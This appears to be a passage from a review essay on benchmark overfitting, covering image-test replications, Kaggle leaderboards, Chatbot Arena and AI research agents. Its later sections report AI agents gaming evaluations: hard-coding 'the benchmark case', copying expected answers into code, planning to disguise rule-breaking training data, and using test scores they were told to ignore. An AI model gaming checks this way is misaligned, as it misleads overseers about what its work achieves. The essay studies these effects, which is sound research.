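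Large training sets can also expose a model to the kinds of distortion a benchmark tests. When researchers trained classifiers only on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, they could be confident that heavy blur or digital noise was new to the model. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of distortion as ImageNet-C. A model trained on LAION may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it has seen blurry pictures, which is Chollet's second way of raising a score, even if its developers never thought about the benchmark.

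Li and colleagues designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people in a laboratory. The new images are further from LAION than ImageNet-C is (about 70 versus about 40) on a standard measure of how different two image collections look to a neural network. The models' scores also varied much more than on older benchmarks. Yet the best models matched or beat the best human participants, which is fairly strong evidence that some models can cope with distortions nobody prepared them for.

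The low scores of the other models are harder to interpret. In early trials, current models handled the simpler distortions well, so Li and colleagues chose harder ones. They then cite the finished benchmark's difficulty as one sign that its distortions are unfamiliar. This is partly circular because they had selected for difficulty, although the distance measure does not have this problem. Here the designers adapted the test to the models, which can make models look worse at handling novelty in general than they are.

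Li and colleagues also describe the six distortions in their paper. A developer who reads it can now add mosaics, bent lines or similar distortions to the training data. A high score from that developer's next model would then no longer show that it can handle unforeseen distortions.

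## What measurements of overfitting have and have not detected

The ImageNet-C study measured how much of a gain remains when the kind of test case changes. Most attempts to measure overfitting keep the kind of case the same. Researchers score methods developed against one test set on a second set, drawn from the same source or as close to it as possible. If the methods do worse on the second set, part of the difference may be an adaptivity gap. The results have been surprisingly reassuring, but these comparisons detect algorithmic adaptivity much better than human adaptivity.

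### Public and private scores on Kaggle

The largest comparison uses Kaggle's records. Kaggle normally splits test cases at random between the public leaderboard and a private set used for the final ranking. Entrants learn their private scores only after the competition ends, so the amount by which the public score exceeds the private score is an estimate of the adaptivity gap.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy. In the four most popular of these, improvements in the public score came with similar improvements in the private score. One of the four had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test cases. A single attacker with that many submissions could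 have gained about 12 points on a two-class test of that size, but no such overfitting appeared.

The best submissions have usually had the most tuning, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% separately. In a contest to predict customers' purchases, this group's public scores were about one point higher than its private scores, on accuracies of around 55%. In a speech recognition contest, the private scores were higher, again by about a point.

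They then asked whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. For each submission, they took its total number of mistakes and calculated how much the two scores would differ if the cases were split into two parts at random. In three of the four competitions, large differences were more common than this predicts. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as one would expect from adaptivity. But the calculation treats every submission as if it had its own random split, when they all share one and many probably come from the same software. Also, with test sets this large, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

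In most of the 34 accuracy competitions, the average difference was within two points either way, but five had larger gaps. One had a split that was not properly random, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. In the other three, either the public or the private part had between 90 and 209 cases. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these five as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. That is a fair reason, but overfitting should be easiest on small test sets, so the reassuring result applies mainly to large ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum.

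Varoquaux and Cheplygina compared public and private scores in eight medical imaging competitions. They measured how much the two scores typically differed and compared this with the winner's lead over the method at the 10% mark. In five competitions, the typical difference was larger than the lead, so the ranking at the top meant little. In a sixth, where programs had to outline collapsed lungs on X-rays, private scores were lower than public ones by more than the winner's lead. They call this overfitting, but say that differences between the two sets of images can also cause such a shift.

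### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most benchmarks have no private half, so someone has to collect new test cases. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for the two most popular image benchmarks, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the same collection as the originals, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done the first time. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr with upload dates similar to the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels.

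A new test set made in this way may differ slightly from the old one, so a fall in the score can have three causes. If A is a model's accuracy, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the sources they come from, then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. The second, which Recht and colleagues call the distribution gap, is the difference in difficulty between the two sources for that model. The third is sampling error, about one point for the new ImageNet set.

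Every model did worse on the new pictures:

| Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older type of method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

A single model's drop in accuracy doesn't show which bracketed term is responsible. But later models had been through more years of tuning on the same test sets, so if tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost more accuracy, and progress on the new images should have slowed or stopped. Instead, the rankings hardly changed, and each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

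Those slopes look almost too good, but a harder test can produce them by itself. Recht and colleagues give a simple model in which each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The accuracy is then

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. Making the pictures harder on average raises μ and moves every classifier the same distance down the curve. A model at 98% is out in the thin tail of the curve, so this costs it only a few points, while a model at 86% loses many more. The CIFAR-10 results fit this remarkably well. Converting the accuracies in the table back into positions on the curve gives a shift of 0.45 for the best model and 0.45 for random features. On ImageNet, the shift is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for the best model, a small increase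 that is close to the limits of sampling error.

An experiment with the ImageNet labels confirms that small choices can greatly change the difficulty of a test. Each worker saw a grid of photographs and picked those that showed, say, a particular breed of dog. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool, which differed in how often workers had picked the photographs. All the labels were correct. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with the least often picked photographs, 3.2 lower on the middle set and 2.1 higher on the set with the most often picked ones.

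The first of these was the main replication. Workers picked its photographs 73% of the time, the closest rate to the originals' 71%, so this measure does not explain why that set was so much harder than the original. Recht and colleagues still consider a difference between the sources the most likely cause. They concede that adaptivity might have inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount, which would leave the rankings intact. Testing for that would require pictures set aside at random when the benchmark was made.

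### Why similar models leave less room for luck

One reason for the lack of overfitting may be that the models are so alike. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, define the similarity of two models as the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong. If two models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made their mistakes independently, their similarity would be

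μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)

For the 66 ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had collected, this formula gives an average of 0.62 over all pairs, but the actual average was 0.85. All 66 models were right about the same 27.8% of the pictures, and all were wrong about another 4.7%.

If two models have the same true accuracy and disagree on a share d of n test cases, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(d/n). On the 50,000 ImageNet pictures, that is 0.17 percentage points for a typical pair with d = 0.15. If the models made mistakes independently, d would be about 0.38 and the standard deviation would be 0.28 points. A researcher who keeps the higher-scoring of two similar models therefore gains less from luck than if their mistakes were independent.

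Mania and colleagues calculate that the standard union bound allows about 257,000 models to be tested on ImageNet with 95% confidence that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity between models allows about four times as many. They reach 100 million by assuming that some images are easy for every model and that models make independent mistakes on the rest. These assumptions are not quite true, but they expect the real pattern of mistakes to allow even more models.

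These numbers apply to models fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can also help when an analyst reacts to each score, provided that a fairly small set of representative models covers all the models she might try. They do not show that a whole research field meets this condition. However, an automatic search on CIFAR-10 that adapted to its own results produced very similar models. Twenty picked at random had an average similarity of 97.5%.

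Similarity between models can also hide overfitting. Researchers borrow each other's techniques, which is probably one reason their models make the same mistakes. If a widely borrowed technique happens to suit the old test pictures in particular, it inflates all the scores together. The ranking then stays the same, and every model's score drops by about the same amount on a new test set. Recht and colleagues found this pattern and could not rule out overfitting as the cause.

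### What an insight does to both scores

If the wildlife researcher's photographs from the second forest had been a Kaggle test set, converting her training photographs to grey would have raised both the public and private scores. The difference between them would have stayed near zero because both halves of the test set came from the same forest. Comparing two halves of data from one source therefore can't show how much a method depends on somebody having studied that source.

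Rebuilt test sets have the same limitation, and it gets worse the more closely they copy the original. Recht and colleagues matched the categories, search terms, dates and labelling instructions of the original benchmarks. If a designer had noticed that ImageNet photographs usually have the object near the middle, and so decided to crop the edges, cropping would probably help just as much on the new photographs, because they come from the same website and went through the same selection.

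Another weakness in Kaggle's design affects even the same-distribution claim. Entrants can download all the test inputs, including the private ones. Someone could label a few hundred by hand, or look for clusters, and then fit a method to those particular cases. This would raise the private score along with the public one, and only a third set of fresh cases would expose it. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that entrants could fit the private inputs without the labels, but they assume that this was not widespread or large enough to matter. That is plausible for a test set with hundreds of thousands of cases, but they can't check it with their data.

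### Swapping study designs

Anyone who runs a benchmark study has to choose the methods to compare, the data and the performance measure, as Sauer notes in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods* (2025). Researchers who introduce a new method usually make all three choices themselves. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tested what happens when somebody else makes them. They used what they call cross-design validation, in which they took two methods for the same task, reproduced the results in each paper, and then ran each method with the other paper's data, competitors and criteria.

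They did it for two tasks in biology. PINSPlus and NEMO are methods for sorting cancer patients into subtypes using several kinds of molecular data. SFMEB and MBCdeg are methods for finding genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another, and their designers tested them mainly on simulated data.

| Method | On its own paper's design | On the other paper's design |
|---|---|---|
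| PINSPlus | Clearly best, with significant survival differences in 25 of 34 data sets | Among the three worst at finding survival differences |
| NEMO | Best or joint best on two of four criteria | Still best, with significant differences in 16 of 34 data sets |
| SFMEB | Best in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Generally good, but failed in some settings | Last in 10 of 15 settings |

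The result for PINSPlus is the most striking. Both papers took their data from the same public cancer archive, and the PINSPlus paper covered all ten cancer types in the NEMO paper. It had found significant survival differences for nine of them. Nießl and colleagues attributed the change mainly to how the two teams prepared the data. For breast cancer, the teams had almost the same number of patients (622 and 621), but the PINSPlus team kept 363,763 measurements of a chemical marker on DNA, while the NEMO team kept only the 5,000 that varied most.

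This experiment can detect human choices that a public and private split would miss, because a different team prepared the second test. It can't show which choices were responsible, or whether anyone made them because of the results. The designers may have adjusted a method until it suited their data, or picked data that suited the method. Nießl and colleagues also knew the methods less well than the inventors did. They fixed the settings before looking at the results to avoid favouring any method, but the inventors might have chosen better settings. Some methods' strengths also went untested. SFMEB does not need the data to be normalized first, which helps when normalization is likely to go wrong, but the MBCdeg paper's simulations did not include that kind of data.

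Four methods are too few to say how common this is, and Nießl and colleagues could choose only from papers with public code that still ran. NEMO, the one method that held up, had the least flexible evaluation design, which may be relevant. Its inventors reused the data and criteria from a comparison study they had already published, so they had less freedom to fit the test to the new method.

### Finding a signal in shuffled data

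Varoquaux and Cheplygina illustrate "overfitting by observer" with an experiment from *I Tried a Bunch of Things* (Skocik, Collins and colleagues, 2016). The experiment used real recordings of electrical brain activity from 30 people who were watching for either a coloured letter or a digit. A classifier had to tell from 64 frequency measurements which kind of target had appeared. Skocik and colleagues then shuffled the labels, so that no real relationship remained between the measurements and the labels.

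They set aside 15% of the recordings in what they call a lock box and tuned the classifier on the rest by giving each frequency a slightly different weight. A program started with ten random sets of weights, scored each by cross-validation, kept the best and made nine altered copies of it. It repeated the scoring, selection and copying for 200 rounds, trying about 1,800 sets of weights. They measured performance as the probability that the classifier ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, which is 0.50 for guessing.

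| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings used for tuning | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Lock box | 0.52 | 0.49 |

These are averages over 15 runs. The tuned score rose in every run and was significantly better than chance by a standard test in 14 of them. With the original labels, it rose from 0.50 to 0.59, while the lock box score stayed near chance. Without the lock box, a researcher could easily have published the 0.59 as a discovery about the brain.

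A program did all the tuning, so this experiment clearly demonstrates algorithmic adaptivity. Skocik and colleagues say that manual tuning carries the same danger, and there is no reason to doubt this when a person simply keeps whatever scores better. But the experiment does not show how much someone could gain by studying the recordings and coming up with an idea.

It also helps explain why the Kaggle results showed so little overfitting. Every apparent improvement on shuffled labels is luck, but most Kaggle competitions contain plenty of real structure to learn. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that entrants found it easier to make progress than to overfit substantially.

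Skocik and colleagues mention a case from physics in which people's choices seem to have created a false result. In 1967, a group reported that a particle called the A2 meson produced two peaks in their measurements instead of one. A real effect would have required a new theory, but it disappeared when more data came in, and the likely explanation was that the group had selected its data inappropriately. Fresh data can therefore expose human adaptivity when people's choices fit noise, as they apparently did here, but not when they fit a real feature of the data source.

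Readers can rarely tell from a published paper which has happened. Skocik and colleagues point out that the methods section normally describes the final analysis and leaves out the attempts that led to it. They surveyed brain studies that used classifiers and found very few that had clearly taken precautions such as a lock box.

### Language model leaderboards

The studies described so far date from 2022 or earlier and deal with classifiers and statistical tools. Language models have brought new kinds of test, such as Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. New prompts arrive all the time, which might make the leaderboard hard to overfit.

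*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that private testing let some developers adapt to Chatbot Arena. A handful of companies could test several versions of a model before release and withdraw the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 versions in the lead-up to releasing Llama 4.

Picking the best of 27 scores is simple algorithmic adaptivity. If all the versions had been equally good, with independent errors in their scores, the luckiest would have scored about two standard errors above its true level. The versions probably did differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may have been real. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would remove the luck and keep the real advantage. We can tell from the number of versions that a company had the opportunity to inflate its score, but not how much the score rose.

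The second way was to use data from the leaderboard itself. Companies with closed models had much better access to this data than open-source developers did. Even limited additional Arena data could improve results on ArenaHard, a test set from the same source, by up to 112% in relative terms.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* treats this as overfitting to the Arena at the expense of general quality. But fresh prompts from the Arena might not reveal any gap, because a model trained on what Arena users ask and prefer may be better at pleasing them. As with the conversion to grey, the gain can be real for the Arena and still be misleading about other uses. Some of the gain could also come from contamination, if the same prompts appear in both the training data and the test.

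### Separating contamination from adaptation

The obvious way to look for overfitting in a language model is to repeat Recht and colleagues' method and compare the model's scores on old test questions and newly written ones. Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 old mathematics questions correctly and 80% of 1,000 new ones by the same writers. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points. The rest of the difference could arise because the old questions were in the model's training data, because its developers chose between versions by their scores on those questions, or because the new questions are harder.

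Different comparisons help to separate the causes of an inflated score:

| Reason for the high score on the old questions | Does the advantage survive on fresh questions from the same source? | Does it survive on a different kind of question? | Does it survive retraining without the old questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model memorized answers | No | No | No |
| Developers selected versions by test score | No | No | Yes |
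| Developers learned something true about the source | Yes | Often not | Yes |

Researchers can check separately whether the new questions are harder by testing several models that finished training before the old questions came out. If those models also lose 10 points on the new questions, the new questions are probably harder. Testing people is less reliable, because questions can be equally hard for people but not for models. Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 pictures that were hardest for the models as on the original pictures.

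Dates are less useful for telling contamination from adaptation. If a model finished training before a benchmark was published, it can't have memorized the questions, and its developers can't have studied them. Both become possible once the benchmark is published, so either could explain a suspiciously high score on questions published before training ended. Retraining the model without the questions would help show which it was, but usually only the developer can do that, and it is very expensive for a large model.

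A benchmark's organisers can learn more by publishing some questions and keeping others of the same kind private. If a new model improves only on the published questions, it has probably memorized them, or its developers have tuned it to them. If it improves equally on the private ones, memorization is unlikely to explain the improvement. The developers may have learned from the published questions what the private ones would be like, or the model may be better at mathematics. To find out which, the organisers would need to test the model on a kind of question the developers had not prepared for.

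## AI research agents, which adapt in both ways

Language models now do part of the work of improving programs and machine learning methods, and they adapt in both algorithmic and human ways. A research agent is a language model that can edit code, run it and read the results. In a common setup, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized as "autoresearch", the agent gets a dataset, a scoring script and a file it may edit. It changes the file, runs the script, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this without supervision.

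This loop is algorithmic adaptivity, and it has the usual effect. MLE-bench is a set of Kaggle-style competitions for AI agents. Earlier experiments there had found that agents would win medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they could choose their final submission by test score instead of validation score. *AIRA_2* (2026) attributes the difference partly to agents using one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the winner. (Some of it is probably luck, since choosing by test score favours submissions that happen to suit the test.)

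But unlike a program that tries settings at random, an agent also reads the task description, can draw on some of the research literature, and can explain why a change should help. If "human" adaptivity means adapting through understanding, an agent can do it without a human.

### Fast programs for the measured settings

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) speed up small programs that run on a graphics processor. Each of the 22 tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography, began with a working program. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model proposed a new version, and Gallego's software checked that version's answers and timed it in three settings, such as three input sizes. The model then saw the speed in each setting and any errors. The new version replaced the old one only if its overall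 score was better.

Each task also had a held-out setting, such as a new input size or a different cryptographic standard. Gallego ran it only after the search had ended. The instructions required programs to work in any setting, and nobody encouraged the models to game the score.

The models produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the starting version in the measured settings. Sixteen of them (30%) gave wrong answers or failed to show a 5% gain in the held-out setting. A language model audited these 16 failures, and Gallego reviewed its findings. In two cases, the improvement was real, but the held-out setting already ran close to the hardware's maximum speed, so there was nothing left to gain. The other 14 programs, or 26% of the 53, were specialized to the measured settings in some way.

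Some of this specialization came from the scores alone. In one cryptography task, Opus rewrote a multiplication routine to use small lookup tables. In the measured settings, the program called the routine 3 times per thread and ran 2.1 times as fast as the original. In the held-out setting, it called the routine 15 times, ran out of the chip's fastest memory, and ran at a third of the original speed. Opus never mentioned the held-out setting in ten rounds of reasoning, and the new routine was kept because it did well in the measured settings.

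In other cases, the model explicitly tailored its code to the benchmark. One task had a parameter d, which was 2 in every measured setting. Opus added code that runs only when d is 2 and described this as "the benchmark case". The program became 8.1 times as fast as the original in the measured settings but 10% slower in the held-out one, where d was 3. Both kinds of adaptivity contributed, since Opus used information about which case affected the score, and the loop kept the change because the score went up.

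Each model attempted each task only once, on a single type of chip, so the 30% is a rough figure. Gallego later repeated three of the Opus runs. In the task with the parameter d, the new program had no special case for 2. But it was again about 11% slower than the original in the held-out setting, because Opus had sped up only the kind of arithmetic the measured settings used. In the lookup-table task, Opus found no improvement the second time.

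### Removing the held-out setting from the description

Three of the cryptography task descriptions mistakenly revealed the held-out setting. The first runs on these tasks produced four programs with a special case for that setting. All four passed the held-out test, so they count as successes in the 30% figure, even though the test timed only the code written for that setting.

To test the effect of the mistake, Gallego ran the three tasks again with all three models, once with the original descriptions and once after removing the held-out setting from everything the model could read. The table shows speeds in the held-out setting, relative to the starting program.

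| Task | Model | Speed, setting named | Special case? | Speed, setting removed | Special case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak (hashing) | Opus 4.7 | 14.0 | No | 16.0 | No |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.3 | Yes | 11.0 | No |
| | GPT-5.5 | 10.5 | Yes | 10.5 | No |
| Kyber (encryption) | Opus 4.7 | Wrong answers | No | 2.3 | No |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.5 | No | 2.2 | No |
| | GPT-5.5 | 2.3 | Yes | 0.7 | No |
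| WOTS (signatures) | Opus 4.7 | 17.4 | No | 16.8 | No |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3 | Yes | 20.3 | No |
| | GPT-5.5 | 20.9 | No | 20.8 | Yes |

Four programs had a special case for the setting when it was named, but none of those four model and task pairs produced one when the setting was removed.

These special cases must have come from something the model had read, because scores can't explain them. Gallego never ran the held-out setting during a search, so no score contained information about it. Code that runs only in that setting also could not raise the measured score, so the search did not favour it. Only the text differed between the two conditions; the models, the measured settings and the rule for keeping changes were the same.

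An agent can write code for a held-out setting without having read about it in the task description. In the WOTS task, the held-out setting was a hash length of 32 bytes, which is standard in a well-known signature scheme. GPT-5.5 wrote code for that length and several others even when the description no longer named it. Gallego concludes that keeping a setting secret protects the test only if a model can't guess it from a short public list. In two of the scientific tasks, the held-out grids were 192 and 1,536 cells wide. Neither width is a power of two, so these grids exposed programs with special cases for sizes such as 256 and 2,048.

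With only nine pairs of single runs, a split at least as favourable to Gallego's explanation as four special cases to one would occur by chance about one time in seven, even if naming the setting made no difference. The four special cases from the first runs make chance a less likely explanation.

The effect on performance is much less certain. Seven of the nine programs passed the held-out test when the setting was named, and eight passed when it was removed. Gallego emphasizes GPT-5.5's Kyber program, which fell from 2.3 to 0.7 times the original speed when it lost its special case. The special case could have mattered more on Kyber because the held-out setting required different arithmetic from the measured ones, while the held-out settings in the other two tasks used much the same calculation. But the other two models did far better on Kyber with the setting removed. Hiding the setting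 is unlikely to have helped them, so results on this task probably vary a lot from run to run, and GPT-5.5's drop could be partly chance.

### Benchmarks known only by name

In Gallego's experiment, agents learned something about a test that was never used to score them. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies agents that know which benchmarks will be used to score them but receive none of the test examples. Alignment failures are ways in which a model behaves against its developers' intentions, such as deceiving users or helping with harmful requests. Chen and colleagues chose ten such failures and, for each, picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that showed it.

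Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and submitted it to a separate evaluator, which scored it on three to five benchmarks and posted the result where all five agents could see it. The score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap between the model's score before training and a perfect score that the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that failed to improve the model on even one benchmark scored zero overall. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

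The briefing named each benchmark, explained what it measured, and gave the model's current score and a hint for improving it. For one benchmark on hallucination, the hint was to use only what the supplied passage states. Chen and colleagues included the names on purpose, because human researchers also know which benchmarks they are trying to improve. The agents could also search the web, and they shared a literature survey that covered the standard benchmarks for the failure they were working on.

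The agents therefore had a good deal of information about how the tests worked. One agent, while planning to disguise training data that broke the rules, wrote that putting a wrong belief into the question "is exactly what the sycophancy_eval does". Sycophancy means agreeing with whatever the user believes. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and none of the 39 became a reported result. Ten of them involved training data that copied a benchmark's format.

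To check whether the improvements were real, the researchers held out one more benchmark for each failure. It had to test the same underlying behaviour with different material. The agents knew that it existed but nothing else about it.

| Failure | Gap closed on scored benchmarks | What the held-out benchmark used |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
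| Prompt injection | 79% | Agents that use software tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | A new family of attacks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another regulation from a scored benchmark |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from a scored benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
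| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises and repeated pushback |

For all ten failures, the top method on the scored benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. So knowing the names of the scored benchmarks had not led the agents to methods that worked only on those benchmarks. This is better evidence than results on a fresh sample from the same benchmarks would be, because most of the held-out material came from a different source. The evidence is weaker for power seeking and privacy, whose held-out material came from a scored benchmark.

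The agents could also have learned about the held-out benchmarks, because most are public. An agent that searched the literature on jailbreaks, for example, could easily have read about StrongREJECT, its held-out test. It wouldn't have known that it would be tested on StrongREJECT, but it could have learned what such tests usually contain.

### Why one benchmark was not enough

Chen and colleagues think the agents' methods generalized because they had to improve several benchmarks at once. They tested this by giving a team only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the full team had used, the results were −11.9% and 2.0%. However, it closed 69.4% on the held-out benchmark with software tools, so some of the improvement carried over to one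 quite different test.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks used three teams of eight agents, with a different benchmark for each team. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on its own team's benchmark. Each team's winning method changed the average score on three measures the team had not optimized by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average leaves out some of the change, because one measure rose and two fell each time. One of the three was the share of harmless questions the model would answer, which can fall if a model improves on a jailbreak benchmark just by refusing more requests.

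These agents had no test examples to memorize. They learned what raised the score on one benchmark, and the same tricks would probably have raised the score on a fresh sample of that benchmark too. So the adaptivity gap could be close to zero even if the model was hardly any safer against other attacks. Using several benchmarks helped because a trick that raised one score was less likely to raise them all.

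### When the held-out set became a validation set

Chen and colleagues also wanted to test the methods on larger models and in an open-ended audit called Petri. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. For these tests, they chose the method with the highest held-out score among the leaders on the scored benchmarks. Because they used the held-out benchmark to choose, it was no longer an independent test, so they treat it as a validation set for this purpose and Petri as the test. This does not affect the result for all ten failures, for which they used the top method on the scored benchmarks without consulting the held-out scores.

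In Petri, the chosen methods behaved better than the untrained models for almost every failure and length of conversation. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard:

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
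| The winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower ratings mean greater safety. Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard, and moving from there to the top added little or nothing. This is consistent with the later gains being mostly specific to the scored benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that such small models can't become much safer with so little training. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

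### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the ten failures. The ideas covered seven failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea.

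This does not show that the agents had better ideas. The researchers wrote a proposal for the team to implement and score but could not see the result and try again, whereas the agents had about 150 scored attempts per failure. The agents could therefore use both their understanding of the benchmarks and the scores, while the researchers had only their understanding.

The best of 150 scores is also partly luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmarks had about 200 examples on average. For a right-or-wrong test of that size, the 95% margin of error for 150 methods fixed in advance is 15 percentage points. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than the 28 they recruited.

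For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, and they differed mainly in refinements. In another experiment, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not. Both findings suggest that repeated scoring accounted for much of the agents' lead. One could compare insight alone by scoring each agent's first proposal, made before the agent has seen any results, against the human proposals.

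### What the agent already knows

An agent that has seen no scores on a test may still know which methods have worked on it. Piga and Forgione (2026), in *ASIA*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent for system identification, which means building a mathematical model of how a physical system responds to its inputs. The two benchmarks were a pair of connected water tanks and a tiny drone. The agent chose between candidate models using only the training data. On the tanks, it tried 15 candidates, and the one it chose had a test error in line with the best published results.

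Piga and Forgione point out two ways in which test information could still have reached the agent. First, their software logged test scores to monitor progress. They told the agent not to use these scores, but it may have taken them into account in its reasoning. Second, test information can reach an agent through the literature. Advice that a certain type of model works well on a benchmark usually rests on results from the benchmark's test set, so an agent that reads and follows it has adapted to the test set before running anything.

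An agent may have learned during training which methods score well on a benchmark. Human researchers benefit from the same kind of knowledge when they borrow a published architecture, but an agent may have absorbed far more of the literature. This differs from contamination because no test item or answer has to appear in anything the agent reads. Starting a fresh session clears the agent's record of earlier scores but doesn't remove this knowledge.

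The drone experiment shows how much prior knowledge can help. Piga and Forgione gave the agent a summary of the benchmark and suggested that it try models based on physics. The agent's third change was to have the network predict only changes in velocity and rotation, and to calculate position and orientation from those. By then it had matched the best result of a random search of 30 configurations. Some of the advantage surely came from knowing ordinary physics, which applies equally to other drones, and some may have come from published test results. Piga and Forgione mention this possible leak but do not measure it.

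### Who adapts, or what they learn about the test

It is more useful to classify designers by what they learn about the test than by whether they are people or programs, which would group all these agents with random search. In Gallego's experiment, removing a few words from the task description changed the code that the same models wrote in the same loop.

Bertran and colleagues found a similar contrast with agents that build machine learning models. The agents that overfitted so often in their study had access to the validation examples. In the main experiments, the agents saw only scores, and in one version they saw only one bit per model, indicating whether it beat the previous best. The one-bit agents did as well as those that saw exact scores, or better. The comparison between agents with the examples and agents with only scores is less controlled than Gallego's, because Bertran and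 colleagues also told the overfitting agents to maximize the validation score at all costs.

What happens still depends on who the designer is. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the task of identifying Quranic verses in 258 transcripts of recitations. After each attempt, the agents saw a report of their mistakes with the expected answers. Claude Code wrote no verse numbers directly into its program. Codex wrote in between 19 and 41 in each of its three runs, and its error was about a tenth of Claude Code's.

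Askarbekuly and colleagues then withheld the expected answers, added a held-out test set, told both agents about it, and isolated the runs from one another. Codex stopped copying answers, and its programs were better than Claude Code's at finding and separating verses in the held-out recordings. Because all four changes were made at once, the experiment can't show which one made the difference. But an agent can't copy answers it never receives. If it does receive them, a reader can't tell from the final score alone whether it copied them.

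The theory supports this distinction. Gallego proves a limit on how far feedback can inflate a score. The limit grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of bits of feedback and n the number of test cases, and it holds for any designer, human or machine, honest or not. With only three measured settings, the limit is useless in practice, because ten rounds of one-bit feedback already allow an error larger than the whole range of scores. The proof also assumes that the designer's prior knowledge is independent of the test cases. This assumption fails, even before the first submission, if the person or model has read which methods did well on those cases.

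## How hidden test sets and evaluation servers work

Most rules against looking at test data, such as NIST's ban on listening to the recordings in its speaker recognition tests, rely on trust. Even an honest researcher may open a few test cases to find a bug and later forget that an idea came from them. If the organisers keep the data to themselves, the result doesn't depend on the participants' honesty or memory.

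When a benchmark has a hidden test set, the organisers withhold the test labels, and sometimes the inputs too, from participants. The organisers score entries on an evaluation server, a machine they control that returns limited feedback.

### What organisers can withhold

| What the organisers withhold | Effect on algorithmic adaptivity | Effect on human adaptivity |
|---|---|---|
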